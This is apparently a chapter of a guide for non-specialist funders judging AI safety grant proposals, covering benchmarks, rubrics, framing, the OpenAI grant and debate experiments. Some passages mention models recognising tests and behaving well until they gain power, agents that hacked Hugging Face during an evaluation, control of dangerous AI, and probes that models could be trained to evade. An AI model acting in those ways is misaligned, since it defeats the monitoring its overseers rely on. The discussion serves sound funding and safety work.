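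In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS told Thomas-Walters that the programme aims to get strong people into the field faster, more than to be the only reason they got a job. He cited the alumni survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But only 46% of alumni responded, and "possibly" is a weak claim. He also opposed assigning places at random, partly because mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. That is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but comparing past applicants wouldn't affect who gets a place. If speed is the goal, the same comparison could measure how many months sooner MATS fellows started their first job in the field.

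A harder objection is that a few exceptional fellows, far above the cutoff, may account for most of a programme's value. A funder learns little about them by comparing applicants near the cutoff. These fellows were also the most likely to succeed without help, so the funder can't assume that the programme did more for them than for the rest.

Even with a large difference in placement, the employer might have hired someone just as good without the programme. In that case, the programme has changed who does the job without adding a researcher to the field. Fellows can't tell whether this happened, but the hiring manager can say, if asked, who came second and how much worse they would have been. A placement rate also favours programmes that send people to large, well-known employers. It can miss a graduate who spends two years setting up an organisation, and it counts a badly matched job the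 same as an excellent one.

### Safety benchmarks

Applicants often promise to raise a model's score on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A higher score does not prove that risk is lower, though funders may treat it as proof. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measure anything beyond a model's general capability.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" compares how models rank on each safety benchmark with how they rank on general capability. To measure capability, it takes the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. If the two rankings match closely, a company can improve its safety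 score just by building a more capable model. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting that improvement as progress on safety.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, correlated much less. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The choice of formula could also change the result. Of two ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the one that also rewards correct answers correlated closely with capability, while the one that compares only confidence and accuracy hardly correlated with it at all.

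When a truthfulness score closely matches capability, companies will probably improve it anyway in the course of their ordinary work, so a grant to raise it has less counterfactual impact, even if truthfulness is important. The match doesn't prove that capability causes the improvement, since the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, concludes that safety and capability are only partly linked. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from greater capability alone.

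Another problem, found in newer research, is that benchmarks with the same label often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks for the same capability usually produced similar rankings, but those labelled as measuring refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near zero or negative, so a model that did well on one could easily do badly on another. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several things, and the study doesn't treat low agreement as proof that the tests are badly made. But a funder can't take a good score on one of them as a sign of general safety.

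*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must decide whether an agent's behaviour was unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe cases the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe case and scores 0.690. This is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some degree. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2p / (1 + p), so a score of 0.690 means that about 53% of the cases were unsafe.

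The same audit shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across 18 models, performance on R-Judge had almost no correlation (+0.02) with performance on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests. Across only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which might have suggested that one kind of safety comes at the expense of the other. AgentHarm did agree well with a separate jailbreak test (+0.72), but both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports claims only about that compliance.

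Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and manages its memory. Suppose a model scores 65% on a standard harness and 90% on one with memory features designed by the model's developer. Both scores could be correct, but only the first is comparable to the scores of other companies' models on the standard harness. Similarly, if the probe team reported 95% for its method and 60% for a rival's, the funder would need to know whether both ran under the same conditions.

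A non-specialist can ask four questions of any applicant who relies on a benchmark. What would a program score if it always gave the same answer? Do larger models score higher without the applicant's method? Does a second benchmark for the same property agree? Who chose the harness, and did every method use it? Good answers don't prove the work is sound, but an applicant who has never considered the questions probably hasn't tested the method very hard. The funder should also remember projects that have no benchmark to report, such as governance research, theory, and attempts to build a test for a danger that nobody can measure yet.

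### The argument for written rubrics

Most grantmakers combine several proxies, usually in their heads. In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI safety funders should use rubrics instead. A rubric is a set of written criteria with points or weights, fixed before anyone reads the proposals.

He had worked for five years at an organisation that ran yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Its rubrics gave a project up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their income. Where the judges couldn't use numbers, the rubric described in detail what would earn each point, and several independent judges scored it. The scores were public, so applicants could see why they had won or lost.

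He had also applied for money for CAIP, and he describes refusals from Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic and recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CAIP had cost about $2 million, and by the time he published his argument it could no longer pay its staff and had stopped operating. He therefore had a grievance and a personal stake in the subject, but he published the refusals, so readers can check part of his case.

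Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed refusal, praising CAIP's policy ideas but doubting its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record, without giving scores. It had published six criteria for governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it assessed them "holistically", and he could match the letter to only three of them. He argues that without written scores, grantmakers can't tell whether they are following their principles or their tastes. A grantmaker who wants to favour a project unfairly under a rubric has to write down something false, which most people dislike doing. With a rubric, applicants would also know what to aim for, or whether to apply at all. And because AI risk funders rarely find out which grants worked, he thinks they can't rely on experience to correct their habits.

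He sent the five funders an advance copy, and some of their staff had already given him their objections. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria, which the homelessness competitions disprove. The manager also said that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. This is a better objection, because a single rubric could make them all overlook the same things. The fund's investigators scored each application from −5 to +5, and a grant needed an average above a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. But the fund didn't specify what earned a +3, so the score recorded an overall impression.

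Another grantmaker raised Goodhart's law. If funders counted meetings with congressional staff, groups might arrange hundreds of pointless ones. The head of CAIP answered that the rubric could also score the quality of the meetings, and that a well-designed rubric is seldom worth cheating on. His experience with shelters supports this, but a clean, occupied bed is very close to the result a shelter's funder wants, while a meeting with a congressional aide is many steps away from a lower risk of catastrophe. He complains that citations to governance papers are a poor measure of whether the papers helped, and counts of meetings or edits to bills may have the same flaw.

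A third grantmaker once suggested scoring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01% would score 100. He later decided that these were too hard to estimate accurately and that funders mostly had to make qualitative judgements. The head of CAIP replied that a rough number with honest error bars is still better than none. That is true if the estimates can at least rank projects correctly, but nobody has shown that they can.

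He would let a grantmaker overrule a total they think is misleading, as long as they write down why first. He also thinks a large funder can afford to design rubrics. He estimates that Open Philanthropy could have hired a couple of full-time staff to do it with half a per cent of the more than $100 million a year it was then giving to AI governance.

### Rules against overall judgement

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared rule-based judgement, where a formula combines the evidence the same way every time, with holistic judgement, where a person weighs the same evidence in their head. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and the people in only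 6–16%.

The gap is larger in hiring, which has more in common with grantmaking. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) found that predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information, and at 0.28 when experts did. One reason is that a formula weighs information the same way every time, while a person might give a reference great weight on Monday and ignore a similar one on Thursday.

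In many of these studies, researchers could set the weights using records of how earlier cases had turned out, but an AI safety funder has hardly any such records. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) partly solves this problem by showing that formulas with equal weights also tend to beat expert judgement, as long as a higher score on each item predicts a better outcome. A funder could therefore start with equal weights and still become more consistent. But if applicants have learned to game an item, or the item never had anything to do with reducing risk, the formula will repeat the same mistake every time.

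Adding up points can also go wrong because a high score on one quality can't always make up for a low score on another. Suppose one proposal scores 9 out of 10 for soundness, team and counterfactual impact, but 1 for relevance, and another scores 6 on all four. The first wins, 28 to 24, though it would accomplish almost nothing. Multiplying the scores instead puts the second ahead, 1,296 to 729. A simpler solution is to set a minimum for each essential quality and add up points only for proposals that meet every minimum.

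Letting grantmakers overrule a rubric's total score is risky. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reports that experts who may overrule a formula make too many exceptions, and usually do worse than if they had always followed it. A funder can allow exceptions only for facts that the rubric doesn't cover, and record each one so that it can later compare those grants with the rest.

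MATS provides a warning about the scores themselves. Its mentors rate fellows on four separate qualities, but the selection analysis found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. A reviewer who likes a proposal may similarly give it high marks for everything, and the rubric will then make one opinion look like four. The funder can reduce this halo effect by having different people score different criteria, or by having one person score every proposal on relevance before going on to soundness. It also helps to describe what earns each score. For the probe proposal, a rubric might look like this:

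| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The team can't name anyone who would use the probe | A monitoring team at an AI company says it might | That team has agreed to test it and said what result would persuade it to install the probe |
| Soundness | The team will test the probe only on its own examples | Outsiders will write some of the examples | Outsiders will write them all, and a specialist expects the test to show whether the probe is only recognising wording |
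| Team | Nobody on it has finished a similar project | One member has | One member has, and two former colleagues confirm what that person did |
| Counterfactual impact | Another funder has agreed to pay the full cost | Another funder is considering it | The funder has asked the likely alternatives, and none expects to pay within a year |

A zero in any row would disqualify the application. The funder would ask a specialist separately about the threat model and possible harm, because a high score elsewhere shouldn't make up for a serious problem with either. A non-specialist could fill in the rest with a few phone calls, except that full marks for soundness require a specialist's opinion. An applicant could inflate the relevance score with a friendly letter from a company, so the funder should speak to the person who would install the probe.

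## When applicants and advocates frame the question

The rubric for the probe proposal covers whether anyone would use the probe and whether the team can build it, but not whether a funder worried about AI agents should pay for probes rather than something else. The applicant has often settled that question before anyone scores the proposal, by choosing the problem, the comparison, the measure of success and the experts. These choices make up the proposal's framing, which can mislead a funder even if every statement in the proposal is true.

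### How true statements can mislead

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1981 with an imaginary disease that would kill 600 people. When they offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same options to another group in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, which was now worded as 400 people dying.

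Specialists' answers also depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks but only by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is a set of tasks. Those forecasts are now three years old, but the gap between them still matters because an advocate who wants a funder to hurry can cite 2047 and a critic can cite 2116, both accurately.

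The probe team could likewise choose a flattering comparison. It could report that its probe catches 90% of harmful actions and an older probe only 40%, when a company's real alternative might be a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, costs almost nothing to set up, and catches 88%. The team could also choose a flattering measure. Suppose it reports that the probe catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones. If an agent takes a million actions a week and 100 are harmful, the probe will correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and the company may well switch the probe off.

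Urgency can stop a funder from asking about any of this. Some deadlines are real, as with the two researchers who had other job offers, but a funder can estimate how much harm a delay would have to do to justify skipping a check. Suppose a project would do 100 units of good if it is sound and none if it isn't, it has a 70% chance of being sound, and the money would do 60 units of good elsewhere. Funding it immediately would do 70 units of good on average. A month's investigation that reliably revealed the answer would let the funder switch if the project was unsound. Even if the delay reduced the project's value by 5%, waiting would do 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or 84.5 units. The delay would have to destroy about a quarter of the project's value before funding immediately was better. Real checks are less reliable, so the true threshold is lower, but an applicant who says there is no time should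 be able to say how much value a month's delay would destroy.

Many of the people who know enough to brief a funder also hope to receive its money, or work for someone who does. They may be honest and still describe the field as a set of problems that their own work would solve. A funder can ask them about areas where they will never apply for funding, or pay for a briefing from someone who agrees not to apply for a year.

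### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Supporters of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had to persuade people who couldn't judge its research. In an exchange that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter, cited a Google developer who had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Tallinn chose which expert to cite, and the quotation doesn't show how many other developers disagreed. He conceded that it was hard to assess the value of the institute's research so far in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran GiveWell, replied that this was exactly his issue.

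In 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute. He began by restating its case in his own words, roughly as follows:

1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an AI that is vastly more intelligent than people.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and will act to maximise it.
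3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and people won't be able to stop it.
4. Its utility function therefore has to be reasonably compatible with what people want.
5. Unless its designers take great care, it won't be.
6. Someone therefore needs to develop a theory of how to design a safe one.

Karnofsky's best-known objection was to the second statement. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He called such software a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which carries out whatever plan scores highest. He argued that a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and much safer. He had looked for the institute's reasons to expect an agent, but one paper that supporters recommended assumed the disputed premise by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

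He also thought that if the institute built an AI whose goals it believed were safe, the chance of disaster would be over 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the safety argument. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between safe and unsafe goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, given the stakes. That argument makes investigating an organisation pointless, because no finding can bring its chance of success down to zero. The institute's own leading figures rejected the argument too.

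Supporters had dismissed some of his doubts as a layman's misunderstandings. He wasn't a specialist, but he had found a real gap in the argument just by writing it out. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing.

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew an important part of his reasoning. He had wondered why so few relevant experts endorsed the institute's views, and had guessed that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, probably including the difference between tools and agents. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, reports that after moving to San Francisco in 2013, he learned that AI researchers were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid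 of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, one prominent researcher agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky didn't see any of its critics in the field use his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and now thought it might be much easier to build an agent than a tool this way. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, so there had been no experts whose silence he could interpret.

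Even where experts exist, a funder can learn very little from their silence about an outsider's argument if they ignore most such arguments, good or bad.

Karnofsky still valued feedback loops, in which people try something, see the result and adjust, and still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it was logical and had no obvious flaw. But he had come to trust the effective altruism community more, and had learned about AI researchers' attitudes largely from friends. Someone who thinks AI risk is overstated could say that he had replaced one unrepresentative set of informants with another. He acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

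AI companies now build agents, so the institute was right about the premise he disputed. But he also doubted that a theory designed so far ahead would be relevant, and Open Philanthropy's advisers later concluded something similar about MIRI's research. Writing out the argument showed him where he and the institute disagreed, but it didn't show that the disputed premise was false.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

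Six months after that retraction, Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, made a grant that people still argue about. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had approached it about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support over three years, 60 times the first MIRI grant, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky.

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended mainly on the partnership. The funder expected organisations at the forefront of AI to be essential to making it safe, and wanted to influence one of them. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was also generally willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

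Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates for a partnership, largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI staff reviewed the write-up before publication. Open Philanthropy had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. The disclosure allowed readers to discount the advisers' opinion of OpenAI, but not to learn what an adviser without those ties would have said.

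The write-up discusses what the partnership might achieve but has no list of reservations. Its follow-up questions are whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leading group and whether its leaders still agreed with the funder. None is about whether the grant would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years but doesn't appear to have published one.

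In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, written a month after the announcement, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. Hoffman reasoned that if the sum meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else. He feared that people choosing where to work or donate a year later would see the grant as a sign that the AI safety field approved of OpenAI. Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of applicants, and that a billion-dollar pledge isn't the same as having the money.

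OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was nearly a third of its spending. A reader who compared the grant only with the much larger pledges to OpenAI would worry about endorsement, and one who compared it only with the budget would worry about paying a company to build AI faster.

In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

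Other defenders argue that OpenAI would have existed anyway and could have raised the money elsewhere. One defender said a grant that made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on safety would be an amazingly good trade, but suspected that the real acceleration was much larger. A critic replied that a 0.1% acceleration might do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was very unsure. They disagreed about how much acceleration a given increase in safety focus would justify, a question the 2017 write-up never discussed.

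Events since then haven't settled the matter. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team, and a defender took this as a sign that the grant had worked. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who voted to remove him. Altman was back within days, and Toner left the board. Critics took this as proof that the influence Open Philanthropy had paid for was worthless. Defenders point out that for several days it was quite possible that Altman wouldn't return, so the seat had carried real power. Whichever side is right, people could have raised the objections about endorsement and speed in 2017, and a funder could have paid someone to argue them before it decided.

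AI companies frame their own choices too. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, accused OpenAI in court of effectively trying to steal a charity by becoming a for-profit business. Altman testified in May 2026 that he found it hard even to wrap his head around "that framing", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He argued that the for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. That may be true if OpenAI had to build the most advanced systems itself, but someone who thinks a safety charity shouldn't have been building them would reject that premise.

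### How far apart specialists' framings are

Hill and Brandt disagree about whether the probe will work, and other specialists disagree about whether a working probe would matter. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, written in 2026 for the Lightcone Commons funding round, an anonymous grantmaker plans to fund only work that might delay or prevent a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability with goals that conflict with ours. The grantmaker considers catastrophe almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods.

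From that starting point, the strategy rejects much of what Coefficient Giving and other large funders support:

- **Evaluations** can warn of danger but can't remove it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and the field already has too much money.
- **Interpretability** may help people make AI systems more powerful before it helps them make the systems safe.
- **Control** won't hold a superintelligence, as its founders admit.

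The grantmaker prefers ambitious theory, including work by former MIRI researchers.

The claim about control is true but leaves out the method's purpose. Proponents of control mostly want to get useful work, including safety research, out of systems that are dangerous but not yet overwhelmingly capable. Whether control is worth funding depends on whether AI will stay at that stage long enough to matter. The claim about interpretability is a forecast about which of two effects will come first, and a funder could ask for examples of each so far. The people the grantmaker consults are also a selected group, since the strategy doesn't treat friendship with an applicant as an important conflict of interest.

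Critics of AI risk start instead from how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that a new AI method has no such effect until companies turn it into products and institutions learn to use them. Caution and regulation slow this process most where mistakes are most dangerous. A system will normally have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone gives it power over something important, and a system that badly misunderstands its instructions would fail those earlier tasks.

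Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it, however clever it is. Developers can't prevent misuse just by training the model well, because a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish marketing from fraud. Since nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that AI will escape human control, they prefer defences that help in many possible futures to drastic measures justified by one forecast. This is a strong argument against basing every funding decision on the scenario that most frightens the funder.

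The best reply is that AI could become dangerous before most institutions adopt it. An AI company can use its newest systems for its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so the hack didn't depend on institutions such as hospitals or banks adopting them. A system that recognises easy tests as tests could also behave well until it has more power. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that people have handed work to AI much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests.

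Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the hack was a failure of containment, and that they recommend better containment. The remaining disagreement is about whether such defences will still work as systems improve, and whether early failures will be small enough to learn from. A funder doesn't have to settle this to assess the probe. A cheap, reliable monitor would be useful on either view, while a theory of superintelligent goals would be useful on only one.

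### Four tests for a proposal

A funder can do to any proposal what Karnofsky did to the Singularity Institute's case. It rewrites the proposal as numbered premises, using as few technical terms as possible, and sends the list to the applicant to confirm that it is fair. It then asks, for each premise, which informed person would deny it. For the probe, the result might look like this:

| Premise | Who might deny it | What to ask |
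|---|---|---|
| 1. AI agents will sometimes take harmful actions that ordinary safeguards miss | Someone who thinks permissions and audits are enough | Which real incident would the probe have caught? |
| 2. These actions leave a recognisable trace in the model's internal states | A sceptic about interpretability | Has anyone found the trace in a model the team didn't train? |
| 3. The probe will learn that trace, not the wording of staged examples | Brandt | How does it score on examples written by outsiders? |
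| 4. It will still work on much more capable models | The anonymous grantmaker | Does performance fall as models improve? |
| 5. It will catch things that a cheaper monitor misses | An engineer who builds such monitors | How many harmful actions does only the probe catch? |
| 6. A company will install it and act on its alarms | Someone who has run monitoring at an AI company | How many false alarms a day could the staff handle? |
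| 7. Publishing the method won't do more harm than good | The anonymous grantmaker | Could a developer use it to train models that evade detection? |

If nobody on the funder's list of contacts would deny any of the premises, the list is probably too narrow. A definition may also contain an unstated premise. For instance, an applicant might define "safe" as refusing harmful requests, when the funder is worried about what the model does without being asked.

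Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy applied the same approach to a whole threat model in 2021. He divided the argument that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave a total of about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Because they used the same premises, a reader could see which ones the reviewers disagreed about.

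Listing premises also frames the question, usually in favour of critics. Seven premises at 80% each give an overall probability of 21%, while the same argument in four premises at 80% each would get 41%. People tend to underestimate how much more likely a later premise becomes once the earlier ones are true, and they forget other routes to the same result. The list is therefore better for finding the weakest premise than for calculating an overall probability.

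The funder should also ask the applicant what result would end the project. The probe team might say that it would stop if the probe caught fewer than half the harmful actions in outsiders' examples, or did no better than the cheaper monitor. An applicant who can't think of any such result may be planning to call every outcome a success. Theorists sometimes can't name an experiment, but they can say what they expect to have proved after two years and what they would do if they hadn't. The funder can similarly ask a critic what an AI system would have to do before they took the risk more seriously. If the critic can't answer, the funder should give their confidence less weight.

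Finally, the funder needs a source that the applicant didn't choose. The International AI Safety Report 2026, for example, summarises research on AI capabilities, risks and safeguards. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated representatives to its advisory panel. The report says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a funder could ask anyone proposing an evaluation how they will deal with this. But the report has a framing too. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is prominent among those who take catastrophic risk seriously, and his safety organisation receives philanthropic money. The report was published in February, before the July hack. It is most useful for checking whether an applicant has left out a well-known problem, and a funder could read it alongside Narayanan and Kapoor.

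### Hearing both sides

Goldman advises watching how experts answer each other. This works only if a listener who can't follow all the evidence can still tell which expert has the better case. AI researchers have tested whether listeners can do this, because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested AI debate with questions about long stories. Two AI debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the debate, including the passages they quoted. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. They also did better than judges who heard from a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which might be wrong. Of these judges, the ones with a single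 adviser are closest to the position of a funder who meets only the applicant.

Hearing arguments for both sides doesn't always help people judge. In two experiments from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for both answers to similar questions, and their accuracy didn't improve. Julian Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with skilled human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges who heard the debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard a single adviser. Debate probably works better when the debaters have time to answer each other and must show evidence the judge can check.

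In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of questions, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but gave mixed results on mathematics and other questions where everyone had the same information. A dispute about the probe resembles both kinds of task, because the funder can check some of the claims but can't follow the technical argument.

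Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions, after hearing from AI advisers. Hearing two opposed advisers improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than hearing one. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, about 15 points, and sceptical judges gained about 5. A funder who is already convinced that AI will be catastrophic, or that it won't, may learn less from a debate than one who is undecided. Such a funder could write down its opinion beforehand and check whether the debate changes it.

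A dishonest or mistaken debater can also hide an error in a long argument. In debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a debater could build a false argument from so many steps that the opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't show where. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate that avoids this in theory, but their proof assumes that a true claim has an argument that still holds if some of its steps are slightly less certain than they seem. A funder can use this idea by asking whether the case for a grant would survive if one premise were somewhat less likely. If it wouldn't, the funder should investigate that premise before paying.

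These experiments differ from grant decisions in ways that mostly make debate look better. Each question had a known right answer, one debater was always defending it, and the two were about equally skilled. Hill and Brandt could both be wrong, and one may be a much better writer. The funder can reduce the difference by following a few steps:

1. Choose the opponent itself, and pay both sides the same.
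2. Give both the same documents, and ask each to summarise the other's case until the other accepts the summary.
3. Have each write an argument and one reply, with a source or test result for every important claim.
4. Check a few of those sources, as Khan and colleagues' software did.
5. Ask both what single fact would change their mind, and try to find it out.

That could take two specialists about a day each for a $400,000 grant. For a $20,000 grant, the funder might just ask one critic to spend an hour on the weakest premise.

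Non-specialists can also learn something from a plain description of a study. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 social-science findings other researchers had reproduced. They were right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When participants were also told how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%. If someone with 67% accuracy is equally good at spotting sound and unsound findings, their favourable verdict doubles the odds that a finding is sound. An endorsement from the invented specialists in the earlier example tripled the odds.

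The result probably carries over only partly to AI safety. Most people have some sense of how other people behave, which helps them judge a psychology experiment, but almost nobody has a similar sense of a model's internal states. The participants also read neutral descriptions, while a funder usually reads the applicant's own. A funder could ask someone outside the team to write a one-page summary of the proposal, including a specialist's rating of how strong the earlier results are. Three or four colleagues could then read it and separately predict whether the main claim will hold up. Their predictions will probably be most useful for the premises about people, such as whether a company will act on the alarms.

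## Using AI models to assess proposals

A funder who can't find a human critic can ask an AI model some of the same questions. Within minutes, the model will explain how a probe works, search for earlier attempts and list objections. If asked, it will also recommend whether to fund the project, and that recommendation will sound as confident as its other answers.

For a non-specialist, asking a model to draft questions for an applicant is safer than asking it whether the method is sound, mainly because the funder has no way of noticing if the model wrongly calls the method sound. If the model drafts a pointless question, the applicant answers it and the funder loses five minutes.

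| Ask the model to | What a non-specialist can check | What still needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method in plain words | Whether the applicant accepts the explanation | Whether the method would work |
| Find related work | Whether each paper exists and covers the subject | Whether an important paper is missing |
| Check whether cited papers support the proposal's claims | Whether the sentence the model quotes is in the paper | Whether the paper itself is sound |
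| List objections | Whether the applicant has a reply | Whether the reply is good |
| Draft questions for a specialist | Whether the specialist thinks they are worth answering | The answers |
| Suggest reviewers | Their publications, employers and ties to the applicant | How good their judgement is |
| Give a score or verdict | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Checking citations is probably the best use of a non-specialist's time. Suppose the probe proposal cites a paper as showing that probes keep working on new models. The funder can ask the AI model for the exact sentence that supports this and the list of models tested, then search the paper for both. If the researchers tried only two small models from the same company, the funder can see without any machine-learning knowledge that the proposal has overstated the result.

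### Prompts written for funders

Fast Forward's *AI Proposal Assessment Tool* is a set of 18 prompts for funders without technical training. The user uploads a proposal to any AI assistant and pastes in a prompt, and the assistant writes questions for the applicant. For example, the prompt about how far the project has got produces a question or two about what exists today and what the grant would build. The tool doesn't recommend for or against funding, and most of the prompts tell the assistant not to summarise the proposal because the funder has already read it.

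The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation offers a training module that takes 60 to 90 minutes. Funders read a short guide, use a cheat sheet to assess one or two invented proposals, and compare their notes with an improved version of each.

Both are meant for judging charities that use AI, such as one that builds a chatbot for tenants facing eviction, but some of the advice also suits AI risk research. In Fast Forward's *Funders, Start Your Prompt Engines*, a Gates Foundation officer suggests asking who will use the tool, in what context, and how anyone will know whether it works. A funder could ask the probe team the same questions.

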